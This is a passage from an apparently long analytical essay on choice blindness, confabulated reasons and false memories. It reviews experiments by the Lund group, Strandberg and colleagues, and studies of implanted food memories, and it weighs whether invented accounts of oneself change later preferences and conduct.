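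A professional magician, Peter Rosengren, helped develop the trick. On a swapped trial, the experimenter holds two cards in each hand, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind the visible one. After the participant points, the experimenter lays the cards face down and slides the hidden one across. The front card stays where it is, almost invisible because its black back matches the tabletop, and his sleeve covers it until he can sweep it into a compartment at the table's edge. The participant loses sight of the picture for about two seconds.

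Each of 120 people chose one face from each of fifteen pairs of women's faces, and the experimenter swapped their seventh, tenth and fourteenth choices. Some had two seconds to look, some had five, and the rest could take as long as they liked. Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter fumbled it, and excluding them left 354 swaps to analyse.

How many swaps people noticed depends on how noticing is measured. By the strictest measure, they noticed 46 swaps (13%), saying at the time that the faces had changed places or just that something seemed wrong. Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the false photographs. Johansson and colleagues counted every swap identified this way, even if the person had also picked unswapped photographs, which brought the total to at most 26%.

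Even this figure may overstate how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, because someone who catches one will watch for the next. When the researchers dropped all trials after each person's first detection, the rate fell further. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time, but no more often when the faces looked very different than when they looked fairly similar.

### Comparing true and swapped reasons

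Participants also explained three choices without a swap, so Johansson and colleagues could compare the two sets of reasons. They expected people defending a face they had rejected to be vaguer, less sure and less enthusiastic. Three raters scored the reasons from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which were for swapped faces, and found no difference. The reasons for swapped faces were about as long as the others, contained no more laughter, and were no more often empty. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those reports.

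Not every reason people give after missing a swap is invented. One participant, shown a solemn face, said he had chosen her because she smiled, and the woman he had actually picked was smiling. The researchers call this an unquestionable case of truthful reporting. That claim is too strong, because the smile may have influenced his choice no more than the fabric influenced the shoppers'. Still, the swap cannot show that he was wrong. Many other reasons, such as a nice face, fit both photographs. Reasons are clearly invented when they mention something only the rejected face had.

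For their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues collected longer explanations from eighty new participants, some of whom they encouraged to keep talking for up to a minute. After removing the swaps that people had noticed and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted about thirty features, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns and types of adjective.

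Two features differed, both only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words when people explained a real choice and 7.8% when they explained a swapped one. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Thirty comparisons at the usual significance threshold should produce one or two differences by chance, and neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, though it would make sense for people to be a little warmer about a face they really preferred. A computer analysis of word meanings also could not separate the two sets. It easily separated the men's explanations from the women's, so the method could detect at least large differences in this material.

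### Swapped opinions

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people may make this mistake because they do not care which photograph they get. Few people, they thought, care much whether a stranger's face is attractive, and inventing a reason takes less effort than working out what went wrong. They said that finding the same effect in moral decisions would answer their objection.

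For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard, with twelve statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, such as whether society should put its citizens' welfare before their privacy. The other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

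A slip of paper with some of the statements on it was lightly glued over the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing statements that said the opposite. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to read e-mail now appeared to agree strongly that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. Before each explanation, he summed up the answer with a question such as "so you do agree that…?" This ruled out a simple misreading, though it may also have made the false answer a little harder to reject.

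Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters then read transcripts with any mention of the rating removed and judged which side each speaker was on. For 53% of participants, all three raters at least once chose the side opposite the participant's original answer. The explanations also matched the strength of the false rating, so people whose false rating showed mild agreement argued mildly.

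These people did have opinions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and Hall and colleagues had left out neutral ratings, which a reversal would not have changed. People noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often, but they still missed 31% of those at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no more likely to notice a reversal than anyone else.

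In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had 180 supermarket customers taste two jams and smell two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and held a different product in each half. After a customer chose a favourite, an experimenter secretly turned the jar over, so the customer's second sample was of the other product. Half of the customers knew they would be given the product they chose to take home. The gift made no difference to how often customers noticed the switch with jam, but with tea, 20% of those promised a gift noticed, compared with 46% of the others.

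Researchers in China have also found the effect. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) swapped faces on a computer screen. Participants noticed the swaps somewhat more often than in Lund when the faces were neutral, but much less often when the faces were sad.

| What the experimenters swapped | Study | Noticed at once | Noticed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
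| Faces | Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 13% | 26% at most |
| Neutral faces | Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 28% | 34% |
| Sad faces | Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 16% | 18% |
| Jam | Hall and colleagues, 2010 | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | Hall and colleagues, 2010 | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 34% | a little over 40% |
| Moral issues in the news | Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 49% | 50% |

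Indifference probably explains some of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it. The detection rates in the table are highest for current political issues, and people who described themselves as politically active noticed more reversals of their answers on those issues than on abstract principles. Answering a questionnaire in a park also doesn't commit anyone to anything. The experiments don't show how many people would miss a swap of something they had agonised over, such as a job or a house.

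### Whether people really fail to notice

Moore and Haggard also suspected that some participants noticed the swap but were unwilling to say so. Contradicting an experimenter is awkward, and a person who knowingly talked about the wrong photograph out of politeness would not be confabulating.

The Lund group's main reply is that people seemed astonished when they learned of the trick. In the 2005 study, before revealing the trick, the interviewer described an imaginary experiment with swapped faces and asked those who had noticed nothing whether they would notice such a swap. Of these, 84% said they would. It would be strange for someone who had silently spotted the swap to make that claim and then act surprised. In the moral survey, people could also easily object without accusing anyone by saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and many did.

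The interviews leave some doubt about the number of detections. In 2005, asking whether anything had seemed odd would have added only one detection to those made at the time. People reported the other later detections in response to more pointed questions. Either some people had kept their suspicions to themselves, or they claimed to have noticed the change once they knew about it.

In *The right face at the wrong place* (2023), Vogel, Hall and colleagues made it even easier to object. Eighty people chose between faces on a computer by dragging a cursor to the one they liked, and they could press a button to say they preferred the other face. When the program swapped the faces, they accepted the wrong one 77% of the time. On other trials the program pushed the cursor off course so that it landed on the face they did not want. They accepted that face only 27% of the time, so they were evidently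 willing to use the button. Politeness might still play some part, because participants could take a swapped face for their own mistake, while a swerving cursor was plainly the computer's fault.

A final set of trials is harder to explain by politeness. In these trials, the program pushed the cursor off course and also swapped the faces, so that people got the face they wanted in the place they had not aimed for. They rejected it 59% of the time. They seem to have inferred which face they had chosen from where their hand had gone, which is the sort of inference Bem described. Vogel and colleagues also cite several studies in which a wish to make a good impression was unrelated to missing a swap. Politeness therefore probably accounts for some missed swaps but not most.

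People may register a swap without being aware of it. Pupils widen when something unexpected happens, so a camera might record a reaction that the person never reports. Johansson proposed looking for such traces with eye-tracking and skin measurements. Hall and colleagues' jam and tea experiment included a rougher version of this test. They counted a swap as detected even if the customer only remarked that the second sample tasted stronger or sweeter than the first, and such remarks made up more than a third of all detections. Customers who made no such remark were, on average, as confident in their choice as those whose samples had not been swapped.

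If bodily measurements do show a reaction, "blindness" is too strong a word for what happens. But speakers would still be inventing their reasons, because they learn nothing from their pupils widening.

### Causes and justifications

The strongest remaining objection is that a participant, like Bortolotti's shopper Swati, may hear "why?" as a request for a good reason. If he looks at the photograph in his hand and says that the woman has nice eyes, he may be telling the truth about her eyes without claiming anything about what went on in his head a few seconds earlier.

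However, Johansson and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would ask for the reasons behind some choices, and then asked why they had chosen as they did. Some answers are plainly about the past, such as "because she had dark hair", from someone who had picked a blonde. Many others are not clearly about the past, such as "I like big eyes", which one participant said after a swap and which could be a cause, a justification or just a remark. Johansson listed as an open question whether participants think they are reporting a mental process or naming a likely cause as they look at the picture again.

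The moral survey is the most exposed to this objection. People can produce arguments for e-mail surveillance on request, as they would in a school debate, so the quality of the arguments is not evidence of where an opinion came from. The survey does establish that people were wrong about what they had answered, since they accepted as their own the opposite of an opinion they had expressed minutes earlier. They may or may not have also been wrong about their reasons.

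### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

Johansson and colleagues point out a more radical reading of their results. If people explain choices they never made as fluently as choices they did make, perhaps they invent their reasons in both cases, and the burden of proof falls on the claim that people report their reasons truthfully.

Two explanations can sound alike and have different sources, so this does not follow. A pupil who remembers the date of a battle and one who guesses confidently may use the same words and tone. The participants may have recalled their reasons on ordinary trials and invented them only when the swap left them with nothing suitable to recall.

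Even if people always infer their reasons from whatever is in front of them, their explanations would be more accurate in ordinary life than after an experimenter has secretly swapped what they chose. A woman who picks a photograph of a face for its smile, and keeps that photograph, will see the smile when someone asks her why she chose it, and will probably mention it. If an experimenter has handed her a photograph of someone else, the same habit leads her to mention that person's earrings. The swap shows that her explanation depends on what she is looking at, but it doesn't show that her explanations are usually false.

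Moore and Haggard point out that experimenters have to go to great lengths to mislead people about their own actions, which suggests that people are usually right about them. They think people generally know what they are doing but are less reliable about why. Vogel's later experiment, which Moore co-authored, shows that people can also be mistaken about which option they picked, but it too needed a rigged computer. The stocking survey fits this argument less well, because shops set out goods in rows every day and nobody had to deceive the shoppers about what they had chosen.

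In their reply to Moore and Haggard, the Lund researchers claim only that people may sometimes confabulate their accounts of some kinds of decision. They add that they would have preferred to find clear differences between the two sets of reasons, because they could then have used those differences to recognise invented reasons elsewhere. People can give invented reasons that neither they nor their listeners can tell from true ones, but the experiments do not show how often people do this when nobody has switched the photographs.

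## Whether an invented reason changes later preferences

To find out whether an invented reason changes a person's preferences, a researcher has to measure those preferences before and after the person gives the reason. For half a century, psychologists used a method to study how choosing affects preferences that can show a change when none has occurred.

### How a preference can seem to change

In 1956, Jack Brehm introduced a method for studying how choices affect preferences. People rate a set of things, such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated the same, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the thing they chose higher than before and the thing they turned down lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. According to dissonance theory, people are easing their discomfort about what they gave up, while according to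 self-perception theory, they are inferring their taste from their choice.

In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that the gap between people's ratings of a chosen item and a rejected one can widen even if they like both exactly as much as before. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for poster A and 8 for poster B, and each rating she gives is equally likely to be exactly right, one point too high or one point too low. One time in nine, she will rate both posters 7. The experimenter then asks her to choose, and she takes B, which she likes more. When she rates the posters again, her errors average out, so A gets 6 and B gets 8 on average. The chosen poster has gained a point on average and the rejected one has lost a point, though her liking never changed.

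The choice contributes to this illusion because the experimenter uses it to decide which poster to count as the favourite. If the woman had chosen by tossing a coin, the experimenter would have counted B as chosen half the time, and the gap would have grown by two points. The other half, he would have counted A as chosen and the gap would have shrunk by two points, so the average change would have been zero.

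Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having participants rate everything twice before choosing, so the choice could not have affected either rating. The second ratings still shifted in favour of the things participants later chose. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the standard experiment 10,000 times with imaginary people whose preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected options still moved apart after hard choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. When both options were attractive, the change came mostly from lower ratings for the rejected one. Dissonance theory predicts both patterns, so finding them in real people had supported the theory much less than it seemed.

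Izuma and Murayama also combined four studies that had avoided the problem. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier review had estimated 0.61. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but less than half as much as the earlier review had estimated.

### Choices that people never made

One solution, used in the card trick, is for the experimenter to decide which option people believe they chose. In their 2013 experiment, Johansson and colleagues swapped three of the six choices that each participant had to explain, so chance decided whether a person received the face she preferred. They could then ignore the real choices and compare people who received the left-hand face of a pair with those who received the right-hand face. At the end of the session, people who had received the left-hand face rated it 0.9 points above the other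 on a ten-point scale, while people who had received the right-hand face rated that one 0.1 points higher. True preferences could not have caused this difference, because they had no influence on who received which face.

This protection disappears if researchers leave out the swaps that people noticed. People who strongly prefer one face are probably more likely to notice when they are given the other, so the missed swaps may come mostly from people who hardly minded which face they got. This may partly explain why participants so often abandoned the face they first chose after a missed swap. Comparing all swapped pairs with unswapped ones is safer, and that difference was still large.

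The final ratings changed less than the choices. After an unswapped choice, people on average rated the chosen face 1.2 points above the rejected one. After a swap, they rated the two about equally, with their original choice 0.2 points ahead. Most of the change came from higher ratings for the face they had first rejected, which averaged 5.2 after a swap and 4.6 otherwise.

A swap also gives people longer to look at the face they rejected, and familiarity alone can make things more appealing. To test this, Johansson and colleagues had twenty people explain real and swapped choices as before, while another twenty held one of the two faces and looked at it for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. When they chose again, people picked their original face about 62% of the time after a swap and 78% of the time after looking at the face they had rejected. Familiarity does not seem to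 explain the whole effect, but the difference was only just significant, and the swap group was also slightly less consistent on the other pairs (83% compared with 88%).

Another solution, known as blind choice, prevents people's real preferences from affecting the choice. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed past too quickly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not change.

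Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, adapted this procedure for faces. Twenty people rated 240 computer-generated faces from 1 to 8. The screen then showed two identical faces for a hundredth of a second, followed by a jumble of facial features, and participants had to say by intuition which face they preferred. After each answer, two different faces appeared, usually ones the participant had rated equally. A coloured frame surrounded the face on the side the participant had picked. Participants later rated the framed faces higher than they had at first, while their ratings of the other faces did not change significantly.

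In further experiments, people who had to pick the rounder face did not come to like the framed faces more, so the frame alone was not responsible. Liking apparently rose only when people believed they had expressed a preference, which fits self-perception theory. The theory has more difficulty explaining the result for people who had to pick the face they liked less. They should have inferred that they disliked the framed faces, but their ratings did not change. Nakamura and Kawabata considered whether picking a face for any reason raises liking for it, which would have cancelled out the effect of the inference, but the result for rounder faces counts against this. They also suggested that picking a disliked face is so unnatural that it may not register as other choices do.

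In their last experiment, Nakamura and Kawabata used a diagram to explain to 22 people, before the final ratings, that nobody could have chosen by preference, and made sure that everyone understood. Ratings of the framed faces still rose. This suggests that a preference can persist after the false belief that produced it is corrected, but the evidence is weak. Ratings might drift for other reasons, so framed faces need to be compared with unframed ones, and the difference between them fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The experiment also had no group that stayed deceived, so we cannot tell whether learning the truth reduced the effect.

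The participants in these blind-choice experiments did not have to give a reason, so believing that they chose something can apparently be enough to make people like it more. An invented reason might add to this effect or make no difference.

### How long the change lasts

The face experiments in Sweden and Japan measured preferences only within a single session. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) followed people for longer in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Their 32 participants in Singapore chose between twenty pairs of faces on a computer. For ten pairs they only chose. For five they also typed an explanation, and for another five they saw the face they had rejected and were asked to explain why they had preferred it.

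About six minutes later, participants rated each face on its own. This removed a possible flaw in the Swedish experiment, where people had rated the face in their hand first and then the other one. Anyone who tended to rate the first face higher would have seemed to prefer whichever face the experimenter had handed over. Taya and colleagues later asked participants to rate the faces again online, and 25 did. The table shows how much higher participants rated their original choice than the other face, on average and relative to the spread of each person's ratings.

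| | Six minutes later | About sixteen days later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose, then explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose, then explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, people who had explained a swapped face still preferred their original choice, but by a smaller margin. Explaining a real choice made the preference stronger. In both cases the face was on the screen while people typed, so the extra attention, rather than the reason they gave, might have changed how much they liked it. But people who looked at a face for longer did not shift further towards it.

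By the second rating, the three averages were almost the same. The interval ranged from 9 to 29 days, though later summaries, including one by Strandberg and colleagues, give it as a week. With only 25 people, the follow-up could have missed a small remaining effect. It also cannot show when the change faded.

### Changes in memory

Misleading people about what they chose could affect their later choices by changing what they remember. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (*Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, 2015) had 37 students choose between 36 pairs of faces, with eight choices swapped. After about fifteen minutes of another task, the students had to recognise a face from each pair and say whether they had chosen it. They recognised faces almost as well after a missed swap (89%) as after a noticed one (93%). But after a missed swap, they correctly remembered whether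 they had chosen the face only 44% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They were right 73% of the time after a noticed swap and 78% of the time for unswapped pairs.

These students might have picked the wrong face again if asked to choose a second time, simply because they misremembered their first choice. Misremembering a choice can also affect what people remember about the options. Pärnamets and colleagues describe an experiment by Henkel and Mather in which people were misinformed about which option they had chosen a week earlier. They then credited that option with more good features than it had, as people normally do with options they really chose.

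The questionnaire experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation* extended this to an event people had seen, a kidnapping in a four-minute film. Participants who had accepted an altered answer usually moved towards it when asked again a few minutes later. They may have remembered the film differently or wanted to stand by what they had just said. The researchers point out that nearly everyone had been willing to contradict an altered answer earlier in the session.

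An invented reason does not always change what a person remembers. One false statement was that the older kidnapper jumped into the car and drove away. A participant who had to defend an altered answer to it said, "I just mean that he jumps in, but he's not the one driving." He reinterpreted the statement so that he could accept the answer without changing his memory of who drove. The researchers left this statement out of their main analysis because so many people did something similar.

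### Two experiments on political attitudes

Strandberg and colleagues ran the closest test of whether the explanation matters, because they had only half of their participants explain the altered answers. In their first experiment, 140 participants rated proposals, such as free homework help for all elementary school students, by marking a line from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The tablet then displayed four of each person's answers again, with two of them altered to lie between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.

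Half of the participants only acknowledged these answers, by reading each proposal aloud and saying where their mark was and whether it meant they agreed. The others did the same and then explained why they held that view. The experimenter avoided discussing their reasons, and everyone could correct an answer at any time. Participants rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

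In the second experiment, 232 people went through the same procedure. The table gives the results of both experiments. Shifts towards the false answer are in millimetres on a 100 mm scale. Shifts for accepted answers are relative to the answers that participants corrected.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers accepted | 51.6% of 277 | 49.6% of 464 |
| Shift after accepting: minutes later | 21.6 | 20.9 |
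| Shift after accepting: a week later | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Opinion on the other side of the midpoint, accepted answers: minutes, then a week later | 73%, 41% | 67%, 47% |
| The same, corrected answers | 10%, 10% | 6%, 8% |
| The same, unaltered answers | 11%, 12% | 13%, 17% |
| Shift after accepting, if people only acknowledged the answer | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Extra shift from explaining, accepted answers | 9.6 (standard error 4.0) | 10.5 (standard error 5.6) |
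| Extra shift from explaining, all altered answers | 3.0 (standard error 3.1) | 3.4 (standard error 3.7) |

The results are very similar. The false answers almost certainly changed what people said later, because the tablet selected at random which answers to alter. Across all altered answers in the second experiment, whether or not people had accepted them, opinions moved 12.1 mm further towards the false answer than they did for unaltered ones. About 7.3 mm of this difference remained a week later, slightly more than in the first experiment.

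Unlike the preferences for faces in Singapore, these attitudes had not returned to where they started. This may be because the political follow-up came sooner. The subject may also matter, since someone who comes to believe that she supports free homework help can find more reasons for it during the week, whereas there is little more to think about in a photograph of a stranger.

### Did the explanation matter?

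When people accepted an answer as their own, the attitudes of those who had explained it moved about 10 mm further than the attitudes of those who had only acknowledged it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons increased the change. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) also treats the result as evidence that confabulation can powerfully change political attitudes.

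This comparison has the same weakness as one that leaves out noticed swaps. The experimenters decided at random who had to explain, but participants then decided which answers to accept. Those who explained corrected 53.3% of the altered answers in the first experiment, compared with 43.6% for those who only acknowledged them. In the second experiment, the figures were 55.6% and 45.7%. Strandberg and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant, but it was about ten percentage points in both experiments.

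Some people may have noticed that an answer was wrong only when they tried to defend it. If they also held the firmest views, the remaining answers would have come from people whose views were easier to change. Their views would then have shifted further on average, even if explaining had changed nobody's mind.

Comparing all altered answers avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to groups. Explaining added 3.0 mm in the first experiment and 3.4 mm in the second, each less than its standard error. A rough pooled estimate is 3.2 mm with a standard error of 2.4 mm, which is still compatible with no effect. A test covering both follow-ups in the second experiment came closer to significance (p = 0.085).

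These small figures don't show that explaining made no difference. In the first experiment, people who only acknowledged the answers accepted 56.4% of the alterations and shifted by 16.7 mm on those, or about 9.4 mm when spread over all altered answers. People who explained accepted 46.7% and shifted by 26.3 mm, or about 12.3 mm over all altered answers. The difference is 2.9 mm, almost exactly what Strandberg and colleagues found. A real effect of 10 mm on accepted answers would therefore look small across all altered answers, partly because people who explained also corrected more of the alterations.

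The simplest kind of selection also cannot explain the whole gap. If the only effect of explaining was that people noticed about ten more alterations in every hundred, and their views on those ten proposals would not have shifted at all, removing these answers would raise the average shift of the rest from 16.7 mm to about 20.2 mm. That is roughly a third of the 9.6 mm gap. The remaining 6 mm is about one and a half times the standard error, so chance could have produced it.

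Strandberg and colleagues also found that people who were more confident in their original answers shifted about as far as those who were less confident, which makes it less likely that firm views explain the gap. Confidence strongly predicted who would correct an answer, as did a good score on three short puzzles that people tend to get wrong when they answer without thinking. But nothing the researchers measured about the participants predicted how far their attitudes shifted.

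If the reasons themselves changed people's minds, we might expect longer explanations to go with larger shifts. In the second experiment, participants spoke for between 36 and 255 seconds, with an average of 93. Among accepted answers, how long people spoke had no detectable relationship to how far they shifted. This is only mild evidence against the idea, because a good argument can be brief and speaking time can include long hesitations.

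When people corrected an answer, however, those who took longer to do so ended up further towards the false position, by 4.4 mm for each standard deviation of extra time. Strandberg and colleagues had noticed informally that these people often began to argue for the false answer before correcting it, and suggest that even this brief argument may have influenced their views. But people who were less certain of their views may have both taken longer to notice the mistake and been easier to influence.

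These experiments don't establish that explaining a false answer increases its effect, though it may well do so. Participants who explained also spent longer with the false answer in front of them and committed themselves to it more publicly. Either could have increased the shift in their preferences, whatever reasons they gave.

### Other explanations for the shift

Strandberg and colleagues prefer a version of Bem's theory. In this version, if a person sees a mark showing that she opposes free homework help, she infers that she opposes it and answers accordingly the next time. Giving a reason adds further evidence of the same attitude. This would explain why merely acknowledging a false answer shifted people's later answers by more than 16 mm.

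The main alternative explanation for any extra effect of explaining is self-persuasion, in which the arguments a person generates change her attitude, whatever she believes about herself. Strandberg and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Janis and King (1954), in which people who argued for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved closer to it than people who did not. The people who argued knew that the experimenters had assigned their position, as did the students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees in the 39-laboratory replication. A person who invents reasons against free homework help might likewise persuade herself, and knowing that the opinion was not hers would not have weakened the effect.

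Self-persuasion less easily explains the shift in the group that only acknowledged the false answers, though these people may have thought of arguments without saying them aloud. Anchoring, the tendency for a value someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it, could explain the shift without any arguments. On this account, a mark at 25 would draw a person's next answer downwards, whoever had made the mark. People who corrected the false answers also saw them and hardly shifted, but they drew new marks, which could have served as anchors instead. Anchoring is a poor explanation for the later choices between faces, where there was no mark on a scale to copy.

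Memory error is harder to separate from self-perception. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people may combine the memory of their real answer with the memory of the false one. If people gave both equal weight, their new answer would fall about halfway between the two, which the researchers say is consistent with the size of the early shift. A person who answers this way might be reporting a changed attitude, or she might be trying to repeat her earlier answer and misremembering it. Self-perception also requires a mistaken belief about the earlier answer, so we cannot tell from evidence of false memories which has happened.

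Dissonance could also play a part if people feel uneasy about an answer that conflicts with their real view. Johansson and colleagues think this is unlikely. In an eye-tracking experiment they report, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one. This suggests that a missed swap causes no surprise, which gives some support to the view that people really don't notice it. But pupil size reflects surprise and mental effort, so the result is only indirect evidence about discomfort.

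### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment could start like that of Strandberg and colleagues, with a tablet altering people's answers at random. At first, people would only acknowledge the answers and could correct them. The tablet would then randomly select which accepted answers each person had to explain, so having to explain an answer could no longer affect whether they accepted it. The researchers would keep an answer in the analysis even if someone noticed the alteration while explaining it. For the other accepted answers, people would spend the same amount of time reading the proposal aloud and repeating their position, so that neither extra attention nor public commitment could produce a difference between explained and unexplained answers.

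The tablet would also show some marks with a label saying that another participant had made them. These marks would lie as far from the person's own opinion as the altered answers did. For half of these, the person would only read the mark aloud, and for the other half she would give the best reasons she could for that opinion. The simplest version of each account predicts a different pattern:

| | Own supposed answer, acknowledged | Own supposed answer, explained | Stranger's answer, read | Stranger's answer, argued for |
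|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Shift | Same shift | Same shift | Same shift |
| Self-persuasion | Little or none | Shift | Little or none | Same shift |
| Self-perception from the answer alone | Shift | Same shift | None | None |
| Self-perception strengthened by the invented reason | Shift | Larger shift | None | None |

More than one of these processes may contribute, so the size of each difference would matter. If explaining one's own supposed answer added 10 mm and arguing for a stranger's also added 10 mm, the arguments would account for the effect. If arguing for a stranger's answer added only 2 mm, most of the effect would depend on believing that the opinion was one's own. Measuring such differences reliably would require many hundreds of participants, given how much answers varied in the two existing experiments.

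The researchers could test for memory error by telling a random half of the participants, just before the last questionnaire, which answers the tablet had altered and what they had originally said. Participants who had only misremembered their answers should then return to their original opinions. If the informed participants stayed closer to the false answers than to their own, their attitudes would have changed as well as their memories.

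The last questionnaire could also include new proposals. One participant might have defended free homework help because poorer parents have less time to help their children, and another because it would reduce conflict at home. If these reasons influenced later preferences, the first person should be more inclined than the second to support free after-school care for poorer families. If both supported it equally, it would be hard to attribute their support to the particular reason either had invented.

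## Whether accounts of oneself change conduct

Ratings like those in the Swedish political experiments are weak evidence about conduct. A person can mark a line 12 mm closer to free homework help without helping anyone with homework, and someone who remembers her earlier answer can repeat it without wanting anything different. What people say they favour can also be very different from what they do. *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* (Dickerson and colleagues, 1992) cites a study by Bickman, who interviewed 500 people about litter. Of these, 94% favoured removing it, but only 2% picked up the litter he had left outside for them to find.

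What people do is better evidence than what they say about themselves, especially if they do it weeks later, in front of someone new, without knowing that anyone is measuring it. But an action doesn't show what caused it. A girl who stops dropping wrappers after hearing that she is tidy may now see herself as tidy, or she may be hoping to hear it again. The results of each experiment on conduct therefore have at least one rival explanation, which some of the experiments were designed to exclude.

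The most direct tests are those in which researchers know that an account is false because they made it up.

### An illness that never happened

*Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, the egg-salad experiment, studied 180 students at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. The abstract implies that all of them heard the false story about their childhood, but according to the method section only 120 did, and the other 60 were controls.

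The students first filled in questionnaires about food. A week later, the experimenters told them that a computer had used their answers to produce a profile of their childhood. They told everyone, for example, that they had disliked Brussels sprouts. They also told 120 of the students that they had once been ill after eating egg salad, and had them say more about it. A catering company then brought in sandwiches with five different fillings, supposedly as a thank-you, and an experimenter who did not know which group anyone was in recorded what each student took.

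Students who had heard the story ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the controls, both the 41 who came to believe it (d = 0.63) and the 58 who did not (d = 0.81). Belief therefore cannot explain the early effect. The researchers suggest that thinking about being ill was enough to put people off the sandwiches.

Four months later, 153 of the students came to another laboratory for what they thought was an unrelated taste test. This time the believers ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than both the controls (d = 0.66) and the non-believers (d = 0.44, p = 0.041). The groups did not differ in how much they ate of anything else. Nobody guessed that the study was about false memories, so the students were probably not trying to please the experimenters.

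The later result suggests that belief in the story kept the avoidance going, but the experimenters could not randomly assign who believed it. People who had never much liked egg salad might have found the story easier to accept. If that fully explained the result, believers should also have eaten less than non-believers on the first day, and they did not. But everyone who heard the story was avoiding egg salad that day, which could have hidden a difference. The comparison between believers and non-believers needs support from other evidence because its p-value was so close to the usual threshold.

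The story may instead have made the food seem dangerous. A person who reads that a batch of yogurt once poisoned some strangers might avoid yogurt without forming a belief about herself. In *Personalized and not general suggestion produces false autobiographical memories and suggestion-consistent behavior* (2012), Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues tested this with 122 students in Canada. Some received a childhood profile showing that spoiled peach yogurt had almost certainly made them ill. Some read a fake health report, dated from their childhood, about many people who fell ill from contaminated peach yogurt. Others received both or neither.

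A week or a month later, the students took part in a supposed marketing study, run by different assistants in a different place. Each spent some time alone with 200 grams of peach, strawberry and cherry yogurt, as well as crackers. Those who had learned of their own illness ate less peach yogurt, adjusting for total yogurt eaten (d = 0.53). The effect was about the same after a month as after a week. The health report had no effect, alone or in combination, and neither story changed how many crackers people ate.

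This is the strongest evidence that a false account of oneself can change conduct, because students were randomly assigned to receive the account. It also counts against disgust as the explanation, since students who read only the health report also had to imagine being ill from peach yogurt, and they ate as much of it as anyone. The result can't be an ordinary taste aversion either, in which a person avoids a food after it made them sick, because Scoboria and colleagues accepted only students who were fairly sure at the outset that this had never happened to them.

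How the story affected yogurt eating is less certain. The eleven students who came to remember the illness ate about 22 grams of peach yogurt, compared with 38 grams among controls. The fourteen who believed in the illness without remembering it did not differ reliably from controls, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. In an earlier experiment by the same team, only eleven students heard the story. They ate less of every flavour of yogurt, but their beliefs about the past had not measurably changed.

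### Whether belief does the work

*The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) combined data from eight experiments, with a total of 1,369 participants, to examine the role of belief in a larger sample. Experimenters gave some participants a false story about a childhood illness and others a false story about loving asparagus the first time they tried it. In the seven experiments that asked people to distinguish belief from memory, about 40% of those who received a false story came to believe it and another 7% came to remember it, compared with 8% and 2% of controls.

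Bernstein and colleagues then estimated how strongly each step led to the next, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The path from the story to belief was 0.24, and the path from belief to liking for the food was 0.26. Their product, about 0.06, is the size of the story's whole effect on liking, and the story had no remaining effect once belief was taken into account. The false story therefore changed average liking only slightly, because most people did not believe it, but liking changed a fair amount among those who did (d = 0.58 compared with everyone else).

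These figures cover what people said they liked and would order, not what they ate. The earliest experiments measured only such statements, as Laney and Loftus note in *False memories matter*. At least two of the combined studies, including the egg-salad experiment in Maastricht, also looked at real food, but the pooled analysis did not use those results. In the other, *The persistence of false beliefs* (2008), Laney, Bowman Fowler and colleagues report that the false stories affected actual food choices. After two weeks, participants were less confident in their new memories, and the effects were weaker but still present.

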